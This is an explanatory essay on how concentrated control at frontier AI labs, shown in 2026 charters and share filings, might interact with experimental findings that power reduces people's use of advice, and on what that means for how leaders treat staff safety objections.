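# How concentrated power at frontier AI labs affects whether leaders listen to internal safety objections

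## The question, and who holds power at each lab

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known in the West. Each employs people to find out how a new model could do harm, and sometimes some of them conclude that the company should test longer, add a safeguard or hold a model back. A handful of executives then decide what to do. The public depends on how well those executives listen, because employees usually see a danger first and people outside the company often cannot check it.

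Some psychology experiments suggest that power makes people surer of their own judgment and less willing to use advice, and others suggest that it weakens their grasp of other people's viewpoints. If these findings apply to frontier AI labs, the heads of those labs will tend to discount safety objections from their own staff. This prediction rests on three claims.

1. The people who lead frontier labs hold concentrated power.
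2. Power changes how people treat advice, and makes them less ready to use it.
3. The change is large enough to show in how lab leaders answer safety objections, whatever else is pulling on them.

All of these claims have to hold. Someone who is 70 percent sure of each claim, given the ones before it, should be only about 34 percent sure of the prediction (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The claim about concentrated power is the easiest to check, since much of the evidence is in company charters and securities filings, many of which became available in 2026. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, listed its shares in June. Anthropic followed in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

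### Power, and what listening would look like

Power means unequal control over things that other people value, such as jobs, pay, computing resources and votes. Structural power comes from a position, a shareholding or a legal right, whether or not its holder feels powerful. A sense of power is a person's own feeling of being able to influence others. A founder who can't be outvoted may feel vulnerable to rivals and suppliers, while a research director with no votes may feel that nothing happens without her. The difference matters because experimenters often manipulate the sense of power, for instance by asking volunteers to recall a time when they had power over someone, while charters and share registers show only structural power.

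A safety objection is a claim by a staff or board member that a lab's decision or practice creates an unacceptable risk. Jacob Coxon made one in September 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), publicly backed part of what Coxon wrote and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. His estimate is not on its own an objection in this sense, because it does not identify a decision that somebody should change.

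Receptivity is how far leaders hear an objection, weigh it on its merits, answer it and do not punish the objector. An outsider can look for signs of each. Leaders have heard an objection if it reached someone able to change the decision in time, so an email that arrives the day after a launch does not count. They have weighed it if somebody examined the evidence, for example by running the missing test, asking an expert with no stake in the launch, or writing down why the risk seemed tolerable. They have answered it if the objector received reasons specific enough to dispute.

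It takes more care to judge how a lab treated the objector. Keeping her job doesn't show she was treated fairly if she lost pay, prospects, access to information or the computing resources for her work. But people leave companies for many reasons, and a company may discipline an employee for a leak without punishing her for the concern behind it. It helps to compare the objector's treatment with that of colleagues who did the same thing without raising an objection.

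A leader can listen to an objection without ending up agreeing with it. Objectors can be wrong, and a chief executive who gave way to every one of them would not be weighing what they said. Leaders also concede for reasons unrelated to the merits, such as a call from a journalist. And if agreement were the test, observers would judge a lab's refusal by whether they themselves thought the model was dangerous. The rate of agreement over many cases is still informative. A company that answered two hundred objections politely and changed nothing would have trouble showing that anybody had weighed them.

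### How to establish a leader's structural power

Job titles are a poor guide to who holds power at a lab. Ben Mann co-leads Anthropic's experimental arm, and the company still considers it fair to call him a co-founder. But *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that he has no say over the special share through which the other founders control the company's votes. It is more useful to ask who controls the shareholder votes, who appoints the board, who can remove the leader, who allocates computing resources, and who can delay a release.

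Shareholders elect directors, and directors hire and fire the chief executive. A chief executive who personally controls most of the votes can replace directors who oppose him, so the board's right to dismiss him has little effect unless he accepts the dismissal.

Founders usually get such control through dual-class shares. The company sells shares with one vote or none to the public and reserves shares with many more votes for insiders, so a small group can own a minority of the business and still win every shareholder vote. The practice is also common outside AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, as did 41 percent of all new listings, compared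 with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter also found that dual-class technology companies beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4 points. These returns don't measure how founders respond to employees' concerns, but they help explain why investors accept the arrangement. If founder control makes leaders ignore internal objections, the effect should also appear at many companies outside AI.

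A company's legal purpose matters as well as who holds the votes. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This legal form protects directors who accept a loss for the sake of safety, but it does not oblige them to accept one in any given case. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic's incorporation, only shareholders with enough stock can sue over how directors balance these interests, so an employee who disagrees with the directors cannot sue as an employee.

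### The five labs in late 2026

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2025 it converted its business into a public benefit corporation that remains "technically under the control of a nonprofit" (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Under the terms OpenAI announced in October 2025, that nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the operating company's directors and can replace them at any time, although it held only about 26 percent of the equity, slightly less than Microsoft. A committee of the Foundation's board can order the company to hold back a model.

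The Foundation's control of OpenAI was largely formal when the restructuring took effect, because nearly the same people sat on both boards, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. A controlling body protects objectors best when it has its own members and its own sources of information, and the Foundation had few of either. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026, so the terms stay private until shortly before a sale, and by September the timetable had slipped towards 2027, as Nolan reported. The public record on OpenAI is therefore thinner than the record on Anthropic.

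Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public, describes two special shares that divide control of Anthropic. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. The other, the Class F share, belongs to a company that seven of the co-founders own, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board. It carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

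The founders' voting power has little to do with their wealth. Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million ordinary shares, in a company where 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent. Each founder therefore owns roughly 1.4 percent, and all seven together own about 10 percent, yet they hold a majority of the votes, which issuing new stock cannot dilute. They have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and doing so will not reduce their control.

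A group still holds this power, not one man. While all seven founders remain, any four who agree can direct the share. If they cannot form a majority, its votes are split in the same proportion as those of ordinary shareholders, which leaves the decision to public investors. The share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days, so two people could direct it shortly before then. The founders may also name ranked successors, and Dina notes that those names are confidential.

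How much the Trust can do is less clear. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Presumably, then, they could stop decisions only through the directors they pick.

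Others may also be able to overrule the Trust itself. Well before the share offering, AI Lab Watch warned in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently change or abolish the Trust on terms the company had not published. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined the charter in force in early October 2026 and found no clause that let other shareholders override the Trust without its consent. Loops concluded that any such clause must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. After the prospectus appeared, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read it to mean that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees receive a separate class of share, which votes only on a few specified matters. On this reading, the Trust is a real check on Dario Amodei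 acting alone but a much weaker one on founders with employee support. Employees gain some leverage because the founders would need their votes, but they could use it only to help the founders overrule the one body that is independent of both groups.

The Trust has also not always filled its seats. According to loops, it had the right to four of the seven board seats in early October, but one of the four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, so the Trust had no majority while the vacancy lasted, and a rule that the chief executive breaks ties gave Dario Amodei the deciding vote. loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before listing, so the tie rule may since have changed. The Trust itself had only four of its five trustees in late October. They included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher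 Stubbs, whose appointment was reported by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Anthropic describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz disagrees in part, saying they look to him like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, trustees who received an objection based on a technical point about a model would need someone else to explain it to them, quite possibly Anthropic's management.

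Google DeepMind is a division of Google, which is owned by Alphabet. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held a little over half of its shareholder votes through shares with ten votes each, according to the company's 2025 proxy statement. Demis Hassabis, who runs the lab, answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Pichai answers to a board that Page and Brin can elect. Power over the lab is concentrated, but Hassabis, who would normally hear a DeepMind researcher's objection, does not hold most of it.

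Meta and xAI are simpler. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive, and super-voting shares give him roughly 60 percent of the votes. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that Elon Musk would be able to control the outcome of every matter that needs shareholder approval. SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, and Musk controls most of them. He also chooses the remaining directors as long as he has a majority of all the votes combined. Musk is SpaceX's founder, chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman.

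SpaceX and Anthropic are both "controlled companies" under Nasdaq's rules, meaning that one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq exempts these companies from several requirements, including the requirement for a majority-independent board, and SpaceX said it intended to use such exemptions.

The table below gives the answers to the five questions for each lab. Any board can in principle stop a release, so the last column lists only those who would normally do so or who have a special right to.

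| Lab | Shareholder votes | Who appoints the board | Who can remove the leader | Who allocates computing | Who can delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation has special rights; investors and staff own most of the equity | The Foundation | The board, or the Foundation by replacing directors | Top executives, through "credits" | Management; a committee of the Foundation |
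| Anthropic | Seven co-founders jointly, 50.1% on general matters | The Trust elects a majority; the founders' share normally decides the rest | The board | Management | Management; the Trust only through its directors |
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, just over half at Alphabet | In effect, Page and Brin | Pichai, for Hassabis; Alphabet's board, for Pichai | Management of Google and Alphabet | Management of the lab and of Google |
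| Meta | Zuckerberg, roughly 60% | In effect, Zuckerberg | The board, whose members he can replace | Management under Zuckerberg | Management under Zuckerberg |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Musk, a controlling majority | Musk | The board, whose members he can replace | Management under Musk | Management under Musk |

Only Zuckerberg and Musk, therefore, hold concentrated power without qualification. Amodei shares his power with six others and faces a board majority that he does not choose. Altman has no block of votes, but he sat on the board of the body that controls his company. Hassabis is an employee who reports to a boss. If structural power alone determined how well leaders listen, Musk and Zuckerberg would listen least and Hassabis most. That ordering can be checked against the record, but the comparison is weak evidence because the five labs also differ in size, age, product and culture.

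### Computing resources as a form of power

Modern AI research runs on scarce, very expensive specialised chips, so whoever allocates them can decide which ideas are tested. Shareholder documents contain little about this power. A prospectus gives total commitments but not how the chips are divided among teams. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, counted $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's prospectus, and Mowshowitz put the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Commitments this large make any delay to a new model costly, because the lease payments fall due whether or not it is on sale.

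OpenAI researchers must apply to top executives for computing "credits" before starting a project, according to The American Bazaar's summary of Financial Times interviews with ten current and former employees. Those who worked on anything other than large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, said executives increasingly refused their requests or granted too little computing to produce a convincing result. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research with seven years at the company, left in January 2026 after repeated refusals and a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought the existing approach was more promising. The month before, Altman had declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that foundational research still used most of the company's computing.

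Tworek's dispute was about which research would succeed, so it does not show how OpenAI treats safety objections. It does show how leaders can limit research through their control of computing, and this works the same way on safety staff. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model behaves differently when it detects a test. To gather evidence, she has to run the model many thousands of times, and the people who decide how much computing she gets may be the same people whose launch the evidence would delay. They can hold up her work without contradicting her by giving her too little computing, which looks like an ordinary budget decision. Safety teams know this, which is why promises of computing have mattered so much to them. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its computing to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems much more capable than people, but the team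 was gone by May 2024, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* recounts.

The reporting line also affects the power to delay a release. In 2026 Chen told OpenAI's staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. He argued that the change would give safety work an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models and launches. Critics told The Next Web that a safety team inside the research organisation has less leverage to block a product than one that reports separately. Both can be right. Staff who join a project early have more chances to be heard, and their objections are easier to act on before the model is finished. But the executive who weighs those objections is also responsible for releasing the model, so the staff's leverage depends on whether they can appeal to someone above her.

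### Formal and practical control

Formal control is the authority granted by charters, contracts and shareholdings, while practical control is the ability to make a decision last. Altman's position at OpenAI looked weak on paper because the directors had the formal right to dismiss him. They did so in November 2023, but four days later he was back and most of those who had voted him out were leaving. This reversal followed what Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, describes as an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors.

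Besides votes, a leader draws practical control from staff who may leave with him, investors who may have backed him personally, and his power to decide much of what directors see. The last of these matters most for safety objections, because a board can't consider a warning it never receives. Outside directors are especially dependent on the leader for information. Vas Narasimhan, whom the Trust chose for Anthropic's board, is chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Directors with careers like his spend only a few days on a company's affairs, while its executives work on them full time.

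Influence can also shift without any change in the documents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI lost its second-in-command, Fidji Simo, and several other senior executives within about a month, and co-founder Greg Brockman became involved in more of the company's business. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* called him "a founder in founder mode". An employee with a concern that summer would have had good reason to take it to Brockman, regardless of the formal reporting lines.

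People without formal control can also have power over a lab's leaders. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting stock in Anthropic, but they also supply its computing, and suppliers that large can get a hearing without a vote. Researchers have bargaining power because every lab wants to hire them. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow the automation of AI research. Nolan reported that two serving Anthropic staff, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, supported parts of Coxon's resignation statement under their own names. Senior specialists are in a position to do that, but a junior engineer on a work visa, with most of her pay in shares she cannot yet sell, has much less bargaining power with the same executives.

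## Measuring how power changes the use of advice

Charters and share registers show who can overrule a safety objection, but not how that person will treat it. The claim that power makes people less ready to use advice comes mostly from experiments in which volunteers guess numbers, such as the value of the coins in a jar. These tasks are very different from deciding whether to release an AI model, but each has a correct numerical answer, so researchers can measure how much advice a person used and whether using more would have helped.

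### The judge-advisor task

In the standard experiment a participant, the "judge", estimates a quantity. The judge then sees another person's estimate, which serves as the advice, and gives a final answer. Researchers calculate how far the judge moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. Suppose she first values a jar of coins at $40, the adviser says $60, and she settles on $46. She has moved $6 of the $20 between the two estimates, so the weight is 0.3, about the average in such experiments.

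If the jar holds $55, her error has fallen from $15 to $9. If she had averaged the two estimates, she would have answered $50 and been only $5 off. Averaging works well here because one estimate was too low and the other too high, so the errors partly cancel. If the jar held $70, both estimates would be too low, and the average would be $20 off, halfway between the judge's error of $30 and the adviser's error of $10. The average's error is never larger than the expected error from picking one of the two estimates at random, and it is smaller whenever the truth lies between them.

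Equal weighting is only right for people who are equally accurate. If the two people's errors are independent and neither person tends to guess high or low, the best weight is

J² / (J² + A²)

where J is the typical size of the judge's errors and A is the typical size of the adviser's. Two equally accurate people should each use 0.5. A judge whose errors are typically half as large as her adviser's should use only 0.2. A low weight is therefore a mistake only if the judge is not as superior as the weight implies.

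### Four studies of power and advice

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies of whether power makes people give less weight to advice. The first was a survey of 208 people about to begin a business degree, most of whom were still working full time. They rated their confidence in their own judgment and their power at work, including their say over pay, hiring and firing. About four of each person's colleagues rated how open that person was to coworkers' input.

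Colleagues gave people who reported more power slightly lower ratings for taking advice. Each extra point of power went with a drop of 0.05 points in the rating, both on six-point scales, so the least and most powerful people would differ by about a quarter of a point. This link depended on adjustments for sex, how long the colleagues had worked together and how good a leader they thought the person was. Without them, the correlation was −0.09, which chance could easily produce in a sample of this size. The researchers also left out ratings from bosses and direct reports, so the survey covers how people with power treat their peers, while a safety objection usually comes from someone more junior.

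Next, 63 undergraduates estimated the tuition fees of seven American universities and rated their general sense of power by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I can get others to do what I want". They then saw the correct fees, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars and presented as a fellow student's answers. Students who felt more powerful moved their estimates less towards these answers.

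Neither result shows that power causes people to discount advice, since confident people may both gain power and ignore others. See and colleagues tested for a causal effect by randomly assigning people to feel powerful or powerless. In an online experiment, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. One group then spent two minutes writing about a time they had power, another about a time they lacked it, and a neutral group about their recent meals. The average weight of advice was 0.19 in the powerful group, 0.28 in the powerless group and 0.26 in the neutral group.

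The neutral group matters because a gap between powerful and powerless people could arise entirely from the powerless deferring too much. The powerful group differed from both other groups, which were nearly the same. The effect was modest. In the example of the $40 and $60 estimates, a neutral judge would end at about $45.30 and a powerful one at about $43.80.

In the last study, 126 undergraduates in a laboratory wrote about having or lacking power and then estimated tuition fees. This time the advice came from real earlier participants, so it was sometimes poor. The powerful group gave the advice a weight of 0.19, and the powerless group gave it 0.25. The study had no neutral group.

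### Confidence as the explanation

See and colleagues argue that power changes how people use advice by making them more confident in their own judgment. In both experiments, the powerful group was more confident in its first estimates than the powerless group, although its estimates were no more accurate. On a seven-point scale, confidence averaged 4.32 in the powerful group and 3.90 in the powerless group online, and 3.78 and 3.18 in the laboratory.

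The researchers used mediation analysis to see how much of power's effect on advice-taking was explained by confidence. They calculated the link between power and advice-taking, then added confidence to the equation and checked how much of the link remained. The table shows the link before and after this step as standardised coefficients, which give the change in advice-taking, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation rise in power.

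| Study by See and colleagues | Participants | Source of power | Link with advice-taking | Link after allowing for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coworker survey | 208 | Self-rated power at work | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Tuition task | 63 | Self-rated sense of power | −0.32 | −0.17 |
| Online experiment | 254 | Writing exercise | −0.16 | −0.14 |
| Laboratory experiment | 126 | Writing exercise | −0.21 | −0.11 |

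Allowing for confidence shrinks the link between power and the use of advice by between 40 and 50 percent in three of the studies. In the online experiment, which had the most participants and the only neutral group, it shrinks by about an eighth. Confidence is probably part of the explanation, but more than half of the effect remains in every study. Because the researchers measured confidence instead of assigning it at random, something else that makes people both surer and less interested in advice could produce the same pattern.

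In the online experiment, See and colleagues tested whether powerful people ignore advice because they are bad at taking other people's perspectives, and found no support for this explanation. Participants answered six questions about themselves, such as whether they found it difficult to see things from another person's point of view. Their scores predicted neither their confidence nor their use of advice. A chief executive may understand exactly why a researcher is worried and still trust his own judgment more, in which case explaining the worry again will not help much. The test was not strong, however, because people who are bad at taking another's perspective may not know it.

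### Whether ignoring advice made people less accurate

The laboratory experiment offers the best evidence on accuracy because its advice varied in quality. After seeing the advice, powerful participants were wrong by $10,015 on average and powerless ones by $8,748. See and colleagues call the powerful group significantly less accurate in their discussion, but the difference is not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.086).

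In a second, stronger comparison, the researchers calculated how accurate each participant would have been after averaging every estimate with the adviser's. Powerless participants fell short of that benchmark by $498 and powerful ones by $1,542, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.013). The paper reports an effect size of 0.45, which would mean that power explains 45 percent of the variation, but this must be a misprint, since the test statistic printed beside it implies about 5 percent. Powerful participants also overestimated how many of their seven answers were right by more than powerless participants did.

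These experiments assigned people to feel powerful at random, so there was no reason to expect the powerful group to be more accurate. Outside the laboratory, some people who resist advice do have better judgment. In three studies, Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich found that "agentic" people (roughly, those who are assertive and sure of their abilities) took less advice than others. Their first estimates were also more accurate, which partly justified their reluctance. By the formula above, a leader would be right to give advice a weight of 0.19 if his errors were typically a little under half the size of his adviser's. Some chief executives may meet that standard on product strategy. That seems less likely on a question the adviser has studied for a year and the executive for an afternoon.

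### Advice from experts

The advisers in See's studies were presented as fellow students or other ordinary people, so participants had no obligation to defer to their guesses about a jar of coins. Safety researchers are specialists, so it matters whether powerful people treat expert advice differently. In *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) reported that powerful people discount advice from experts too.

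Their first experiment used a similar writing exercise with 107 students, who guessed people's weights from photographs. Students who had written about having power ignored the advice completely on 66 percent of their estimates, compared with 34 percent in a neutral group and 26 percent among those who had written about lacking power. People tend to ignore advice, split the difference or adopt it outright, so a low average weight on advice may come from many estimates that ignored it completely rather than from everyone moving a little less toward it.

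In another experiment, with 199 students, Tost and colleagues described the adviser either as an expert, among the top 5 percent of earlier performers, or as average. Powerless students ignored the expert much less often than the average adviser (on 7 percent of estimates versus 31 percent), while powerful students ignored both about equally often (56 percent versus 53 percent). A coin-jar experiment with 132 students produced a similar pattern, though it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

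The researchers propose that an expert threatens a powerful person's standing, which makes him feel competitive and therefore surer of himself and less willing to change his mind. When the adviser was an expert, powerful students did score higher than powerless students on a competitiveness questionnaire, at 5.70 against 4.32 on a seven-point scale. The two groups hardly differed when the adviser was average. But students filled in the questionnaire after giving their final estimates, so some may have felt competitive because they had just rejected an expert's advice. The theory requires the competitive feeling to come first.

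A further experiment dealt with this problem by telling participants that they would later either cooperate or compete with their expert adviser. All 202 participants wrote about having power. Those expecting to compete ignored the adviser on 39 percent of estimates, compared with 15 percent for those expecting to cooperate. The experiment had no powerless or neutral group, so it can't show whether cooperation cancels an effect of power or makes people in general more willing to listen to experts. Either way, the result suggests that an executive who regards the safety team as opponents will get less from its expertise.

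The effects in this paper are much larger than those See and colleagues found. In the coin-jar experiment, the powerless group gave advice a weight of 0.63 and the powerful group 0.14, a gap of 0.49. The gap in See's online experiment, which also used coin jars and a writing exercise, was 0.09. The two experiments used different samples, payments and descriptions of the adviser, so their results do not contradict each other, but they do not support any single figure for how much power reduces the use of advice.

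An investigation at Harvard Business School concluded that Francesca Gino, who co-wrote Tost's paper on power and advice, had committed research misconduct in studies from four other papers, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies the allegations. Harvard's findings do not show that anything is wrong with the paper she wrote with Tost. Tost and colleagues do not say in the paper which of them collected or analysed its data. Some of Gino's co-authors set up Many Co-Authors, a website that collects this information for 138 of her joint papers, but it posts the co-authors' answers without checking them. Readers who set the Tost paper aside lose most of the evidence on experts and competitiveness but keep See's results on power and confidence.

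### Power as responsibility or opportunity

A board usually can't make its chief executive feel powerless, and might not want to, so it is more useful for the board to know why some powerful people take advice and others don't. De Wit, Scheepers and colleagues (2017), in *Whether Power Holders Construe Their Power as Responsibility or Opportunity ...*, compared people who see power mainly as an opportunity to act with people who see it mainly as an obligation to act.

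They first surveyed 49 supervisors in Australia, Malaysia and Israel, and asked each supervisor's subordinates how readily the supervisor took advice. This is closer to the situation inside a lab than See's survey of peers. The survey found no overall link between a supervisor's sense of power and the use of advice. Among supervisors who felt powerful, those who saw their power as an opportunity were rated as taking less advice than those who saw it as a responsibility. The survey found no such difference among the other supervisors. With so few supervisors, it could easily have missed an overall link as small as the one See and colleagues reported, so the two surveys do not conflict.

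De Wit and colleagues then ran an experiment with managers and other professionals in Chile and the Netherlands, and analysed data from 199 of them. Participants estimated the prices of a luxury holiday, a set of office furniture and an American business degree. One group then wrote about a time at work when power had felt like a responsibility, another about a time when it had given them opportunities, and a control group about their last working day. Afterwards, each participant saw an estimate from a supposed expert, such as an employee of a travel company.

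The responsibility group used more of the advice than the opportunity group, by 0.43 standard deviations. It also used more than the control group, but that difference was smaller and missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.088). The opportunity and control groups did not differ reliably. The researchers take this as a sign that powerful people think of power as opportunity unless reminded otherwise. That is a reasonable guess, but not finding a difference between two groups is weak evidence that they think alike.

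In the final experiment, students were team captains and made the team's decisions, while an actor playing their teammate advised them by webcam. Some captains read that they had the opportunity to decide, and others read that they were responsible for deciding. The captains who were told they were responsible again used more advice. Across all three studies, the difference in advice use between the responsibility and opportunity views was 0.45 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.71).

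Confidence did not explain this difference. Captains in the responsibility group were as sure of their estimates as the others, but they rated the advice more valuable. This is compatible with the findings of See and colleagues, because they compared people with more and less power, while De Wit and colleagues compared powerful people with one another. Leaders can be very sure of themselves and still want to hear what others think if they feel they will have to answer for the result. However, the captains rated the advice after using it, so they may have valued it more partly to justify what they had already done.

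Captains in this experiment gave advice an average weight of 0.65, far above the usual level. Their adviser appeared in person and gave detailed reasons, while the advisers in the other experiments supplied only a number. The researchers did not vary how the advice was given, so they cannot say that the reasons caused the higher weight. Still, powerful people may discount a well-argued memo less heavily than an anonymous guess.

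### When resisting influence is useful

Power may also make people harder to influence. *Power Reduces the Press of the Situation*, by Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, reported five experiments in which powerful participants resisted several kinds of influence. In one, students did a dull word puzzle and rated it on an 11-point scale after seeing fake ratings, averaging 9.75, that supposedly came from earlier participants. Students who had written about lacking power gave it an average of 9.55. Those who had written about having power gave it 8.68, close to the 8.56 from students who had seen no ratings.

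This independence is useful when the crowd is wrong. A lab leader who feels powerful might find it easier to hold back a model while investors, rivals and his own sales staff press him to release it. He might also find it easier to dismiss a researcher who wants the model held back. Which he does depends on what he already believes and wants, and the experiment on negotiation supports this interpretation.

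In that experiment, 72 students prepared to bargain with an opponent whom the researchers described as either very competitive or very cooperative. Powerful students and those in the neutral condition both noticed the description and expected a competitive opponent to be aggressive. But it affected only the neutral group's interest in building a relationship with the opponent. Among powerful students, that interest depended on how cooperative they generally were. Hearing information and giving it weight are separate parts of receptivity, and the powerful students did only the first. A leader's ability to repeat an objection accurately in a meeting is therefore poor evidence that it has affected his decision.

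Powerful people were more easily persuaded by their own arguments. Galinsky and colleagues told students to record a speech in favour of an unpopular university policy, such as building over part of a lagoon on campus. Powerful students felt they had more choice about giving the speech than powerless students did, and afterwards they supported the policy more (4.90 against 3.00 on an 11-point scale). The researchers' explanation is that people who think they chose to argue for something feel pressure to believe it. An executive who spends months telling investors that a launch is safe may come to believe it in a similar way, although a brief experiment with students is weak evidence for this.

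These were small experiments. The one on conformity began with 45 students divided among four conditions, and its main comparison only just reached statistical significance. None of the four papers on power reports a preregistered study, where researchers commit to a hypothesis and an analysis before collecting data. Without preregistration, researchers have more freedom to choose an analysis that gives a significant result, so results near the threshold deserve less trust. Attempts to repeat some other findings about power have failed, which is another reason to be cautious about effects produced by having participants write for a few minutes. The link between power and lower use of advice has the broadest support of these findings because it appears with different tasks and measures of power, but the explanations for it are less certain.

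### How safety decisions differ from estimation tasks

Someone can check a guess about the value of a jar of coins by counting them, but a lab may never learn whether a safety objection was right. If it releases a model and nothing goes wrong, the objector may have been mistaken or the company may have been lucky. Leaders therefore get little feedback that would show them they were too confident. Observers also cannot judge how much weight a leader should have given the advice without knowing whether the leader or the objector is usually closer to the truth.

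Many safety decisions also end in a yes-or-no choice about whether to release a model, and See and colleagues note that researchers still need to test how power affects yes-or-no judgments. Suppose a chief executive puts the chance of serious harm from a launch at 2 percent, a safety researcher puts it at 20 percent, and the executive would delay if his own estimate reached 10 percent. If he gave the researcher's estimate a weight of 0.26, as See's neutral group did with advice, he would revise his own to 6.7 percent. With the powerful group's weight of 0.19, he would revise it to 5.4 percent. He would launch in both cases. If he gave the two estimates equal weight, he would reach 11 percent and delay. An effect of power as small as the one See and colleagues found changes the decision only in close cases, but the ordinary habit of discounting advice, which the neutral group shared, can be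 enough to change it, as in this example.

Unlike participants in the experiments, executives can order another test, release the model to fewer customers or ask a second expert. An executive who kept his first estimate but ordered the missing test would score 0 on the weight of advice, yet he would have taken the objection more seriously than one who raised his estimate by a few points and launched on schedule. A company's records of what leaders did after an objection are therefore more useful than any statement of how far they changed their minds.

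The benefit of averaging also depends on people making different mistakes. Staff at one lab often rely on the same test results, so if the tests miss a danger, the executive and the objector may both underestimate it, and averaging their estimates would not correct the error. Finding an adviser with separate evidence would then help more than giving more weight to colleagues.

Most participants in these studies stood to gain a few dollars at most, and they had no reason to prefer one answer over another except that it was their own. A lab leader may gain a great deal, in money and reputation, from concluding that a model is safe. An objector may have interests too, such as a larger budget for her team, which can give the leader a legitimate reason for suspicion that a student estimating the coins in a jar would lack. If he rejects her advice, an observer will find it hard to separate the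 effect of power from the effect of incentives.

Timing also differs. In these experiments, people nearly always formed an estimate before they saw the advice, which gave them something to defend. See and colleagues suggest that the effect of power might weaken if the advice came first, and strengthen if people had committed to an answer in public. None of these studies tested either condition, but an objection raised after an executive has announced a launch date probably faces more resistance than the same objection raised during planning.

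The experimenters also made sure that every judge received the advice. Inside a company, someone has to decide to speak up, and a powerful leader can make that less likely. Tost, Gino and Larrick found in *When Power Makes Others Speechless* that leaders who feel powerful dominate discussion and that their teams communicate less. An executive who would have considered an objection fairly may therefore never hear it.

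## Checking whether power reduces perspective-taking

Perspective-taking means working out what another person sees, knows, thinks or feels. A leader who does it badly can mishandle a safety objection without meaning to. Suppose a chief executive knows that engineers are about to add a safeguard to a new model, and a researcher who hasn't heard about it asks him to delay the launch. If he forgets that she doesn't know about the safeguard, he will find her request unreasonable and may not think to explain. He may also forget that she has seen test results he hasn't.

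The best-known evidence that power reduces perspective-taking comes from a single paper, and other researchers have struggled to reproduce its results. The idea has still spread well beyond psychology journals. In *Why every great leader needs to be a great perspective taker*, Galinsky and Schweitzer (2016) urged leaders to overcome their "diminished motivation to engage in perspective taking".

### The original experiments

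In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky, Magee and colleagues reported four experiments and a correlational study. They used a written recall task to make students feel powerful or powerless. See and colleagues and Tost and colleagues later used much the same task to study advice. Three of the four researchers on the 2006 paper had already used it in *From Power to Action* (2003). The task's instructions describe power as the ability to evaluate another person or to control whether that person gets something they want.

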